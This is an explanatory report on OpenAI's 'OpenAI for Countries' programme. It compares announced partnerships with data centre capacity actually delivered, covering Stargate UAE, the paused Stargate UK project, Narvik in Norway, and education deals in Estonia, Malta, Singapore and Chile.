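# OpenAI for Countries: announced partnerships and delivered data centre capacity

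## The ten-project goal and how to count progress towards it

OpenAI for Countries is a programme of partnerships between national governments and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data centre programme it had announced in the United States that January with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. These data centres are buildings or campuses full of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. Developers give a data centre's size as the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). The OpenAI for Countries agreements now range from a gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi to chatbot accounts in Estonian schools, and OpenAI counts each of these two as one country.

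### The offer of May 2025

In the launch announcement, *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many governments had asked for "their own Stargates". It proposed to help them in coordination with the US government, and presented the result as a democratic alternative to AI that authoritarian states might use to consolidate power. The offer had five parts:

1. OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres on its own soil, which would support the country's control over its data and let it adapt AI to that data in private.
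2. Citizens would get a version of ChatGPT fitted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services.
3. OpenAI would go on developing security and safety controls for its models, including the physical protection of the data centres.
4. OpenAI and the country would together raise a national start-up fund, with local money and some of OpenAI's own.
5. The partner country would invest in the worldwide Stargate programme.

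The fifth part directs money to Stargate, and OpenAI openly linked it to "continued US-led AI leadership". The second part, unlike the first, requires no new buildings in the country, which became important later. A country can have ChatGPT in its schools while OpenAI serves it from data centres elsewhere.

OpenAI planned to "pursue 10 projects with individual countries or regions" as a first phase, and to expand from there. It set no deadline, gave no figure for megawatts or GPUs, and did not define a project. "Pursue" is also a weak verb, since a company can pursue a project for years without anyone building it. Later that month, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced the first deal, restated the goal as ten "partnerships". The change may have been casual, but it loosens the goal further, because a partnership exists as soon as two parties sign.

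### Two scales for judging a data centre deal

The value of a data centre announcement depends on how firmly the parties have committed themselves and how much of the data centre exists. Either can change without the other, so each needs its own scale.

The legal scale starts with the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of shared aims that usually creates no duty to spend or build. A letter of intent states that the parties mean to negotiate a particular deal, usually without binding them to its main terms. An offtake agreement is a binding contract in which a customer commits to buy or rent a set amount of a data centre's computing capacity, so it is the document to look for when assessing what OpenAI will get. A construction contract is also binding, but only between the site's owner and its builder. It shows that somebody is spending money on the site, but not who will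 use it.

The physical scale also has four steps: the site is announced, construction begins, the site has power, and it runs OpenAI's work. Announced capacity is the figure in the parties' public statement, even if it is qualified by "up to" or "potential". Delivered capacity has power and installed chips and is running work for someone, but a site reaches the fourth step only if it runs OpenAI's work.

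Suppose, for example, that a developer announces a 100 MW data centre and names OpenAI as its first customer, based on a letter of intent. The developer borrows the money, signs a construction contract and finishes on time. Meanwhile, its talks with OpenAI over the rent break down, and another technology company signs an offtake agreement for all 100 MW. The country has its data centre and the developer has its income, but OpenAI has no capacity there, although the finished building would look the same if it did.

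Early December 2026 is 19 months after the launch, and a fair judgement has to allow for building time. Because that time varies greatly with permits, chip supply and the wait for a grid connection, OpenAI's own first schedule is a better benchmark than a single norm. In May 2025 it expected 200 MW of the 1 GW Abu Dhabi cluster to go live in 2026, which allowed seven to nineteen months for the first fifth of a site that had strong backing from two governments. Projects that OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025 have had little more than a year, so an unfinished building on one of those sites is not a sign of failure, though the lack of a customer contract or a power supply would be more worrying.

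### Who has signed

Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each under a deal with a different structure, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. The article drew on OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which names all eleven. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer total, but at least three more countries have signed up since: Malta and Singapore in May 2026 and Chile in November.

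| Country | On OpenAI's list, or date of agreement | What the agreement covers | Data centre or computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | January 2026 list | New data centre capacity, public-sector modernisation, workforce training | Yes |
| Australia | January 2026 list | A campus in Sydney, skills training | Yes |
| Norway | January 2026 list | Stargate Norway, research access for universities | Yes |
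| South Korea | January 2026 list | Capacity with Samsung and SK, joint research | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2026 list | Stargate UAE, education and training | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2026 list | An AI infrastructure project, education programmes | Yes |
| Germany | January 2026 list | OpenAI's tools for government agencies, on a cloud under German legal control | In part |
| Estonia | January 2026 list | ChatGPT in secondary schools | No |
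| Greece | January 2026 list | School programmes, a start-up accelerator | No |
| Ireland | January 2026 list | Training for small businesses and founders | No |
| Italy | January 2026 list | Workforce skills, support for start-ups | No |
| Malta | May 2026 | An AI course and a year of ChatGPT Plus | No |
| Singapore | May 2026 | An applied AI lab, jobs, training | No |
| Chile | November 2026 | Training for civil servants, help for start-ups | No |

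Six of these fourteen agreements include a data centre or computing capacity and seven do not. Germany falls between the two groups because, in the January description, OpenAI promises software on a sovereign cloud but does not name a new site for itself. India is not on OpenAI's January list, although OpenAI also has data centre plans there.

OpenAI has not published a rule for membership, so the total depends on who is counting. A looser count would include the partners in Education for Countries, which OpenAI launched on the day it published its list of eleven and called a new pillar of the programme. Four of that scheme's first eight partners were not among the eleven: Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Adding them brings the total to eighteen. Chilean statements imply a stricter count. Chile's science minister called her country the first in Latin America to sign,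 and the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio put the number of other signatories at ten. Both statements conflict with OpenAI's own list, which includes Argentina. Removing Argentina from the January eleven leaves ten, so the Chilean side may have used that list and not counted Argentina's arrangement as a government signature. This is a guess, and that count would still leave out Malta and Singapore.

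### Estonia: a software agreement in use

Estonia has gone further than most countries with the software part of the offer. Its schools use ChatGPT Edu, the chatbot's education version, through AI Leap, a national programme that grew out of a call by President Alar Karis. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries* that the first year reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers across public universities and secondary schools. Four months later, in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) reported over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The later figure leaves out researchers and may cover only schools, so it does not necessarily show a decline.

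According to OpenAI's January report, ChatGPT Edu is in every Estonian secondary school and more than 60% of teachers use it weekly. This doesn't mean every pupil has access, since OpenAI says it usually gives teachers the tools and training first and starts high-school students with small pilots. All these figures come from OpenAI, and they measure use. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying some 20,000 students to find out whether pupils learn more, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

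Early results from other education partners are of the same type. OpenAI reported that over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan completed training, and that 44,000 active users among them sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, which is about 34 each, or roughly one a day. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In a survey, Slovak university staff estimated that they were saving around five hours a week.

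These services have users, unlike many announced data centres. But Estonia doesn't belong on the physical scale, and a tally that counts it alongside Abu Dhabi combines two different measures, teachers reached and megawatts of capacity.

### Osborne and the change of emphasis

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, Britain's chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, to head the programme from London. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described the job as working with governments on AI infrastructure. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described it more broadly, saying governments needed help seeing how AI fitted into their economic strategy and services such as health care and education.

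Five weeks later, OpenAI was emphasising the broader version. On 21 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum at Davos, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced new work in six areas, none of which was data centres: education, health, AI skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up accelerators.

The argument for the new list rests on the "capability overhang", OpenAI's term for the gap between what AI tools can do and what people use them for. OpenAI estimated this gap by measuring how much reasoning its models did for each subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the US$20-a-month plan. Users at the 95th percentile used about seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Use per person differed about threefold between countries. If the main problem is low use, training and school accounts do more for a country than another data centre. OpenAI warns that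 Plus subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen users, which makes the comparison between countries less reliable. OpenAI also sells the product it says people underuse. These problems don't disprove the gap, but they are a reason to want outside measurements before treating adoption as the main bottleneck.

OpenAI still pursued data centres. RTÉ reported the Davos announcement as an effort to persuade governments to build more of them, and Osborne's own post mentions "AI-ready infrastructure" among the ways a country can gain from AI. At an investment summit in Toronto in September 2026, Osborne said that OpenAI was looking at data centre partnerships in Canada (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). Yet when OpenAI described the programme in May 2026, its list of local priorities that a partnership might serve left out data centres,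 the first item in the offer a year earlier. The list consisted of education, workforce training, public services, start-up support and AI literacy.

Osborne still leads the programme. *Gitex 2026*, a report from a technology summit in Dubai on 7 December, calls him OpenAI's head for countries (Cabral, 2026).

### Malta, Singapore and Chile

The agreements with Malta, Singapore and Chile follow the new emphasis, but their commitments differ considerably. OpenAI (2026) announced the Maltese agreement in *OpenAI and Malta partner to bring ChatGPT Plus to all citizens*. Under this agreement, people who complete a course by the University of Malta receive a free year of ChatGPT Plus. A state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages the distribution.

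Singapore's deal is larger. In *Introducing OpenAI for Singapore*, OpenAI (2026) committed more than S$300 million to the partnership and promised its first applied AI lab outside the United States and more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which signed for Singapore, describes the agreement as an MoU and states that the money is OpenAI's. A large public promise can therefore accompany even the least binding type of agreement. How far OpenAI is bound to spend the money depends on any contracts that follow.

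Chile's MoU comes with no such promise. Science minister Ximena Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, and OpenAI announced it on 17 November 2026 as a partnership to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help local start-ups. The deal has support from a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes the pact as non-binding, with the details still to come, and OpenAI states, "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment".

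El Mercurio, which obtained the three-page memorandum, reported that it also rules out any commitment to infrastructure in Chile (republished in Grupo de Diarios América, *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao*, 2026). The two sides will explore the use of products such as ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex, and the ministry must agree to any purchase separately. OpenAI does get monthly working meetings with the ministry, and the newspaper called the agreement a way into the Chilean state.

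Chilean critics have focused on data. Gael Yeomans, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, asked whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The memorandum leaves the terms for handling data to future contracts. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates objected to OpenAI itself, and asked whether Chile wanted to depend for its technology on a company he thought had so little ethics. Patricio Cofré, a partner at the consultancy EY, welcomed the plan to train civil servants but thought the hard part would be carrying it out with clear rules on data and measurable results. So far Chile has only signed the memorandum and scheduled meetings, but it counts as much as Abu Dhabi when progress is measured by number of countries.

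### Has OpenAI reached ten?

Counted by signatories, OpenAI passed its ten-project goal within nine months of the launch, when it had eleven partner countries. It now has at least fourteen. The wording of the goal supports counting this way, because OpenAI promised to pursue projects, soon renamed them partnerships, and never wrote that each one had to include a data centre. Governments may also prefer partnerships that don't require one. A small country that wants better-trained teachers has little use for a gigawatt of GPUs, and OpenAI has said since the start of Osborne's tenure that it does not offer one model for all countries.

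The rest of the launch text, however, would have led a reader in May 2025 to expect ten places with new data centres, or at least serious plans for them. OpenAI introduced the programme as an initiative "within the Stargate project", described the partnerships as "formalized infrastructure collaborations", and said it was launching the programme because governments wanted help with building. By that standard, OpenAI is short of ten even if every announcement counts. The January list has six such countries, and adding Germany and India would bring the total to eight.

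The data centre reading is the better test of the original offer, because data centres are the part that is expensive and hard to reverse. It also makes the status of each site more important than the total. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, and Microsoft has taken over the site in Norway. Among the other plans, Abu Dhabi's had a size and a year for its first phase from the outset, while OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) said only that Argentina had "great potential to host" a Stargate project.

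## Abu Dhabi: the first and largest site

Stargate UAE is the programme's first and largest site. OpenAI expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor its partners appear to have announced that any of it is running.

### A campus, a cluster and a first phase

News reports give the size of the Abu Dhabi project as 5 GW, 1 GW or 200 MW. These figures are consistent because the 200 MW is part of the 1 GW, which is part of the 5 GW.

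| Part | Size | Intended users | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers | No firm date, and plans reportedly under revision |
| Stargate UAE, a cluster on the campus | 1 GW | OpenAI | 2028 |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | OpenAI | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 10-square-mile site that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE a week later.

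Most of the confusion about the site's capacity comes from the term "first phase". The Commerce Department used "Phase 1" for the whole gigawatt, whereas G42 uses the term for the first 200 MW, one of five equal steps. In June 2026, the Emirati state news agency put the first phase at 500 MW in a report that Emirates 24|7 published as *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also gives 500 MW for 2026. The 300 MW beyond G42's figure might be for another customer, or it might be an error.

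The 200 MW figure has better support. The builder was still using it in September 2026, and satellite images from November 2025 showed only two buildings under construction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, counts each building as 100 MW in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

### Who does what, and under which contracts

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is building the cluster. According to Converge Digest, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site together, Nvidia will supply GB300 systems, Cisco will provide networking equipment, and SoftBank is backing the project. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

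If so, OpenAI is a tenant, but neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have published an offtake agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement refers to an "agreement" with its partners and lists two investments: the Abu Dhabi cluster and Emirati funding for American sites. It doesn't mention any obligation for OpenAI to rent capacity, or give a price, term or number of megawatts. A binding contract may still exist, since companies seldom publish such contracts, but there is no public basis for saying that OpenAI must pay for the gigawatt, or even for the first 200 MW.

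The clearest sign of a firm commitment is G42's signed contract for construction of the first phase, reported in Structure Research's *G42 signs 200MW Stargate UAE construction deal to development first 200MW phase*. The wider campus was less certain in October 2025, when Maccioni, writing for Reuters, noted earlier reports that the two sides had not finalised the deal because of American concerns about the UAE's ties to China. G42 was also seeking other customers for the remaining 4 GW. It told a Dubai conference that month that it was in "deep discussions" with American cloud companies, and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google and Microsoft among the companies in advanced talks.

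Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and power. But he warned that without long-term commitments from big Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". The risk seems greater for the 4 GW than for Stargate UAE, which at least has a named user.

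### The timetable for the first 200 MW

The Commerce Department described the May 2025 ceremony as a ground-breaking. According to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images, land clearing for the first two buildings began on 9 June.

On 16 October 2025 G42 reported that construction was "well under way" and that it had bought all the equipment with long delivery times. It expected to deliver the first 200 MW in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years. The same day, Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* that Khazna would build "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, a period ending between April and October 2027. This is later than G42's date for the first 200 MW, but he may have meant a larger part of the site.

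The most precise target came that December from Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42. He told a conference that the first 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that more than 5,000 workers were on the site and that the builders had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

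In June 2026 the state news agency gave a looser date in its report on Al Mubarak's visit to Washington, saying the first phase should start operating "before the end of this year". On 4 September, Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that it remained on track to deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter. The project had therefore missed Al Mubarak's target but could still meet OpenAI's original one. Khazna did not explain the later date. War in the Gulf is a plausible cause, as DW reported that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed hardware deliveries, but no public evidence links those delays to this site.

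The most recent independent entry is from Epoch AI, which on 23 November 2026 listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with 0 MW of current computing power. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so the zero is weak evidence of the site's current state. The same page projects that both buildings would be operational by 1 December 2026. Epoch AI based this estimate on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is over a year late and now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but work on them was moving faster. If they had not caught up, they would open between March and June 2027.

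The first phase is under construction, and there is no confirmation that it has power or is running OpenAI's work. Even if Khazna announced that it had delivered the 200 MW, that would not show that the site was running OpenAI's work, because Khazna supplies the buildings, power and cooling but not the chips.

### American approval for the chips

Exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE need US permission, which was slow to come for G42. The US planned to allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The first licences, issued in October 2025, included none for G42. US officials were worried about the company's past links with China, and the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of the deal.

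G42 received its first approval in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Al Mubarak said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time. The approval was too small for the 200 MW first phase. Epoch AI estimates that 200 MW would support as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. To reach that total, each GB300 would have to match about seven H100s, which is more than it can do. G42 would have needed further approvals, or its American partners would have had to bring in chips under their own licences.

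The UAE announced its first shipments of Nvidia chips in May 2026 (The National, 2026). The number meant for Stargate UAE is not public.

A new rule then removed most of the remaining obstacles. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July, lets the Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without individual licences. The law firm Steptoe identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* names OpenAI and Oracle among the American ones. Export licences should no longer hold up the first phase of Stargate UAE, whichever partner buys the chips.

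The later phases are less certain. G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department reapproves them by then. Most of the gigawatt will still be unfinished at that point. OpenAI and Oracle face no such deadline, so they could import the remaining chips themselves, but that would change who owns and pays for the equipment.

### The promise to invest in American sites

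The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, but accounts of the terms differ. ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* cites a New York Times report that G42 and its partners would invest a dollar in American data centres for every dollar they invested in the Emirates, totalling tens of billions of dollars in each country. The Star instead described the UAE as matching the value of the chips it received. Under The Star's version, the UAE would owe nothing until chips arrived, and would owe less in total because buildings and power equipment would not count.

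Both versions are separate from the UAE's much larger pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which covers AI, energy, manufacturing and other sectors. When the first chip licences were issued in October 2025, the UAE had not broken that pledge down into projects.

Al Mubarak said in June 2026 that the UAE was "exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago". The state news agency also reported that cooperation had beaten its first-year targets, but gave no figure for data centres or for Stargate. Some Emirati money is in the American Stargate programme. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a founding partner alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. But MGX took that role in January 2025, four months before the matching promise. MGX also raised $49 billion for AI deals in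 July 2026, and some of that may end up in American data centres. Without a list of investments, outsiders cannot check whether the UAE has matched any investment dollar for dollar.

### The Iran war

War broke out in February 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have struck them with missiles. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guard called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", so the damage was intentional.

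Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name in April. They released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and four of the six said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting buildings underground and the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The redesign also included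 drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

Two of the people expected the first phase to continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters used "first phase" for the whole 1 GW cluster, which it put at $30 billion. On that reading, the dispersal would affect only the other 4 GW, and all of OpenAI's announced capacity would stay at the planned site.

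G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This does not rule out moving most of the later buildings elsewhere. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities", without giving a date or a number of megawatts. It had told Fattah and colleagues almost the same thing a week earlier and declined to comment further.

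Fattah and colleagues also reported that the campus had apparently stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase while OpenAI was pulling back from other sites abroad. There is no sign that OpenAI is pulling back from Abu Dhabi. It paused its British project in the same month that Iran issued its threat, but it has announced no pause in the UAE. Its software work there is expanding. On 2 November, after Altman met the crown prince, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

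## Britain and Norway: a paused project and a site taken over by Microsoft

OpenAI stepped back from two European data centre projects within a week in April 2026. It paused Stargate UK on 9 April. On 14 April Microsoft agreed to rent capacity in Norway that OpenAI had planned to use under the name Stargate Norway. Both projects had the same developer, Nscale, a London AI cloud provider then about two years old. Nscale builds or leases data centres and rents out the GPUs it installs in them. OpenAI never signed a contract to rent capacity in Norway, and there is no public evidence that it had one in Britain.

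Press reports often confuse Nscale's sites. Of the four below, only Cobalt Park and Narvik had any connection with OpenAI.

| Nscale site | Intended customer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, England | OpenAI | Project paused, no reported construction |
| Loughton, Essex, England | Microsoft | Microsoft has withdrawn, no grid power until the 2030s |
| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI and Microsoft at first, now Microsoft | Under construction, with completion of three buildings due in 2027 |
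| Glomfjord, Norway | ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | Six months behind schedule in October |

### What OpenAI offered Britain

OpenAI and the British government signed an MoU in July 2025. OpenAI called its commitments "non-binding", according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. They included exploring the use of AI in public services, developing British AI capability and researching security. OpenAI also said it would add to its British staff, then about 100 people.

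The data centre plan followed on 16 September, around the time of President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described a partnership with Nscale and Nvidia to run OpenAI's models in Britain. The partnership was meant for work in which legal jurisdiction matters, such as critical public services, finance and national security. Nscale would expand its British sites and Nvidia would supply the chips. OpenAI would "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs in Q1 2026", with the potential to reach 31,000 over time.

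This wording committed OpenAI to very little, because the company could explore an offer and then decline it without breaking its word. The 8,000 figure was a maximum, and there was no date for reaching 31,000.

Later reports made the plan sound firmer and bigger. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* attributed to the project the value of a wider package of technology investments that the government promoted at the same time. OpenAI's announcement gave no price for Stargate UK.

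OpenAI expected the project to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park that already had about 35 MW of data centre capacity. When OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026, Computer Weekly found no planning applications for new data centre capacity there and no construction. Any GPUs that OpenAI rented at Cobalt Park in the first quarter of 2026 would have had to go into existing buildings.

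### The pause and the reasons for it

OpenAI said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and move forward when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment. TechRound, quoting Reuters, printed a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI also said that London was home to its largest research hub outside the United States. OpenAI had also used the word "explore" in September, so in pausing the project it withdrew a schedule more than a commitment.

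The complaint about energy has a solid basis. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). A data centre draws power day and night, so this gap adds a lot to its running costs. But British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and high prices can't explain why OpenAI failed to sign a contract in Norway, where power is cheap.

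The complaint about regulation is harder to assess because, as TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI gave no specifics. Most commentators thought it referred to copyright. The government had planned an exemption to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works, then faced a backlash from artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa. In late March it adopted an interim position without the exemption. The timing fits the copyright explanation, but the connection to Stargate UK is weak because OpenAI had presented the project as a way to run its models for British users, which a rule about training data would affect only indirectly.

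Two members of the House of Lords disagreed about this in comments to Computer Weekly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright disputes. He accepted that energy costs and overstretched investment plans might have deterred OpenAI. Chris Holmes, a Conservative, blamed the government for leaving everyone uncertain about copyright and wanted a general AI bill.

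Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought both of OpenAI's reasons were genuine but "unlikely to be the whole story". He pointed to OpenAI's planned stock market listing, rising construction costs and fragile chip supplies, and suggested that the pause might also put pressure on ministers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before the listing. Those efforts best explain events in both countries, though energy costs may still explain why OpenAI kept a plan to use Norwegian capacity and announced no equivalent for Britain.

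OpenAI does not appear to have restarted the project since. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reported that Google was taking an Nscale data centre in London. That site is some 400 km south of Cobalt Park, so the report doesn't show that Google has replaced OpenAI in Stargate UK.

### Site visits and the scaffolding yard

In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project. The Next Web's summary of the investigation kept the word "apparently". A company that rents computing capacity can leave inspecting the land to the developer, and OpenAI had promised only to explore renting. The finding is more awkward for the British government, which had presented the wider investment package as proof that the country was competitive in AI.

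An earlier Guardian investigation examined Nscale's plan for a supercomputer with 23,040 GPUs in Loughton. In March 2026 the reporter Aisha Down visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction, although Nscale had said the facility would be operational by the end of the year. Nscale also said it had bought the land, but land records still showed another owner.

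The Loughton scaffolding yard was never part of OpenAI's Stargate UK project, though many accounts include it. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Nscale described Loughton as a project with Microsoft and then introduced Stargate UK "separately". The yard is evidence of how far Nscale has progressed in Britain and how the government checks investment promises. The Guardian found that ministers had announced a £1.9 billion contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The technology department admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

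Microsoft has since left Loughton too. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) cited a Telegraph report from October that the site could not get grid power until the 2030s. Nscale said it was looking for other sources of power and remained committed to Britain, but the Telegraph thought the plan depended on finding another large customer. Røise also wrote that OpenAI had dropped its plans in Essex in April, which repeats the confusion between the two sites.

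Microsoft's withdrawal partly supports OpenAI's complaint about British conditions, although the obstacle at Loughton was the supply of electricity rather than the cost, which was OpenAI's complaint. A smaller Nscale project with BT and Nvidia is going ahead and will provide up to 14 MW at three existing BT sites, so it does not need a new campus.

### Narvik: how Microsoft replaced OpenAI

In July 2025 Nscale, the Norwegian investment company Aker and OpenAI launched Stargate Norway in Narvik, a town inside the Arctic Circle with cold air and plentiful hydropower. The target was 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to be an anchor customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). OpenAI called itself the "initial offtaker", and a source told CNBC that it wanted about half of the 230 MW campus (about 115 MW), according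 to Quartz.

In September 2025, Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion deal with the joint venture that Nscale and Aker had set up for the Norwegian site. OpenAI had put its name to the project two months earlier but had not yet signed a contract.

On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional Nvidia Rubin GPUs at Narvik, with delivery in 2027. The announcement didn't mention OpenAI or Stargate. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks about capacity at the campus but had not reached an agreement. Neither company appears to have said which terms they could not agree on.

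OpenAI disputed that it had left. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," a spokesperson told CNBC, adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it does elsewhere. OpenAI may therefore still use chips at Narvik, but as a customer of Microsoft's cloud.

### Construction at Narvik

The site has builders, and in May 2026 Nscale secured $790 million in committed loans from four banks and Norway's state export finance agency (Nscale, 2026). The lenders may add another $790 million for a further 115 MW but have not committed to it. The extra 115 MW is half of the campus's 230 MW, so the second loan might pay for the half that OpenAI once wanted. Nscale has not said so, and the loan could equally pay for an extension beyond 230 MW.

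Hent, a Norwegian contractor, now has contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW, a little under half of the announced 230 MW. It had already agreed to build one of them, with a capacity of 25 MW, and the other two add 75 MW (Fenstad, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2 September 2026). Work has begun and should finish in 2027.

Nscale will almost certainly miss the original target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. At the end of August it had about 25,000 GPUs active across all its sites, and Hent's buildings will not be complete until next year.

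Fenstad also described OpenAI as a customer at Narvik, four and a half months after Microsoft took over the capacity. The remark was background in an article about a building contract, and Fenstad gave no evidence of a new deal. Two days later, The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) named Microsoft as the customer there. Since OpenAI had said it would go through Microsoft, Fenstad's description probably still reflects the 2025 plan.

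Two other reports from the autumn give no reason to think that Microsoft is leaving Narvik, although readers could take them to mean that the site is in trouble. In November Microsoft declined an option for a site in Texas, worth tens of billions of dollars, that would have more than doubled a contract with Nscale. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) illustrated the story with a photograph of Narvik. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) described a Norwegian project that was six months late because of leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and building delays. That project was Glomfjord, which Nscale is developing for ByteDance.

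### Nscale's order book

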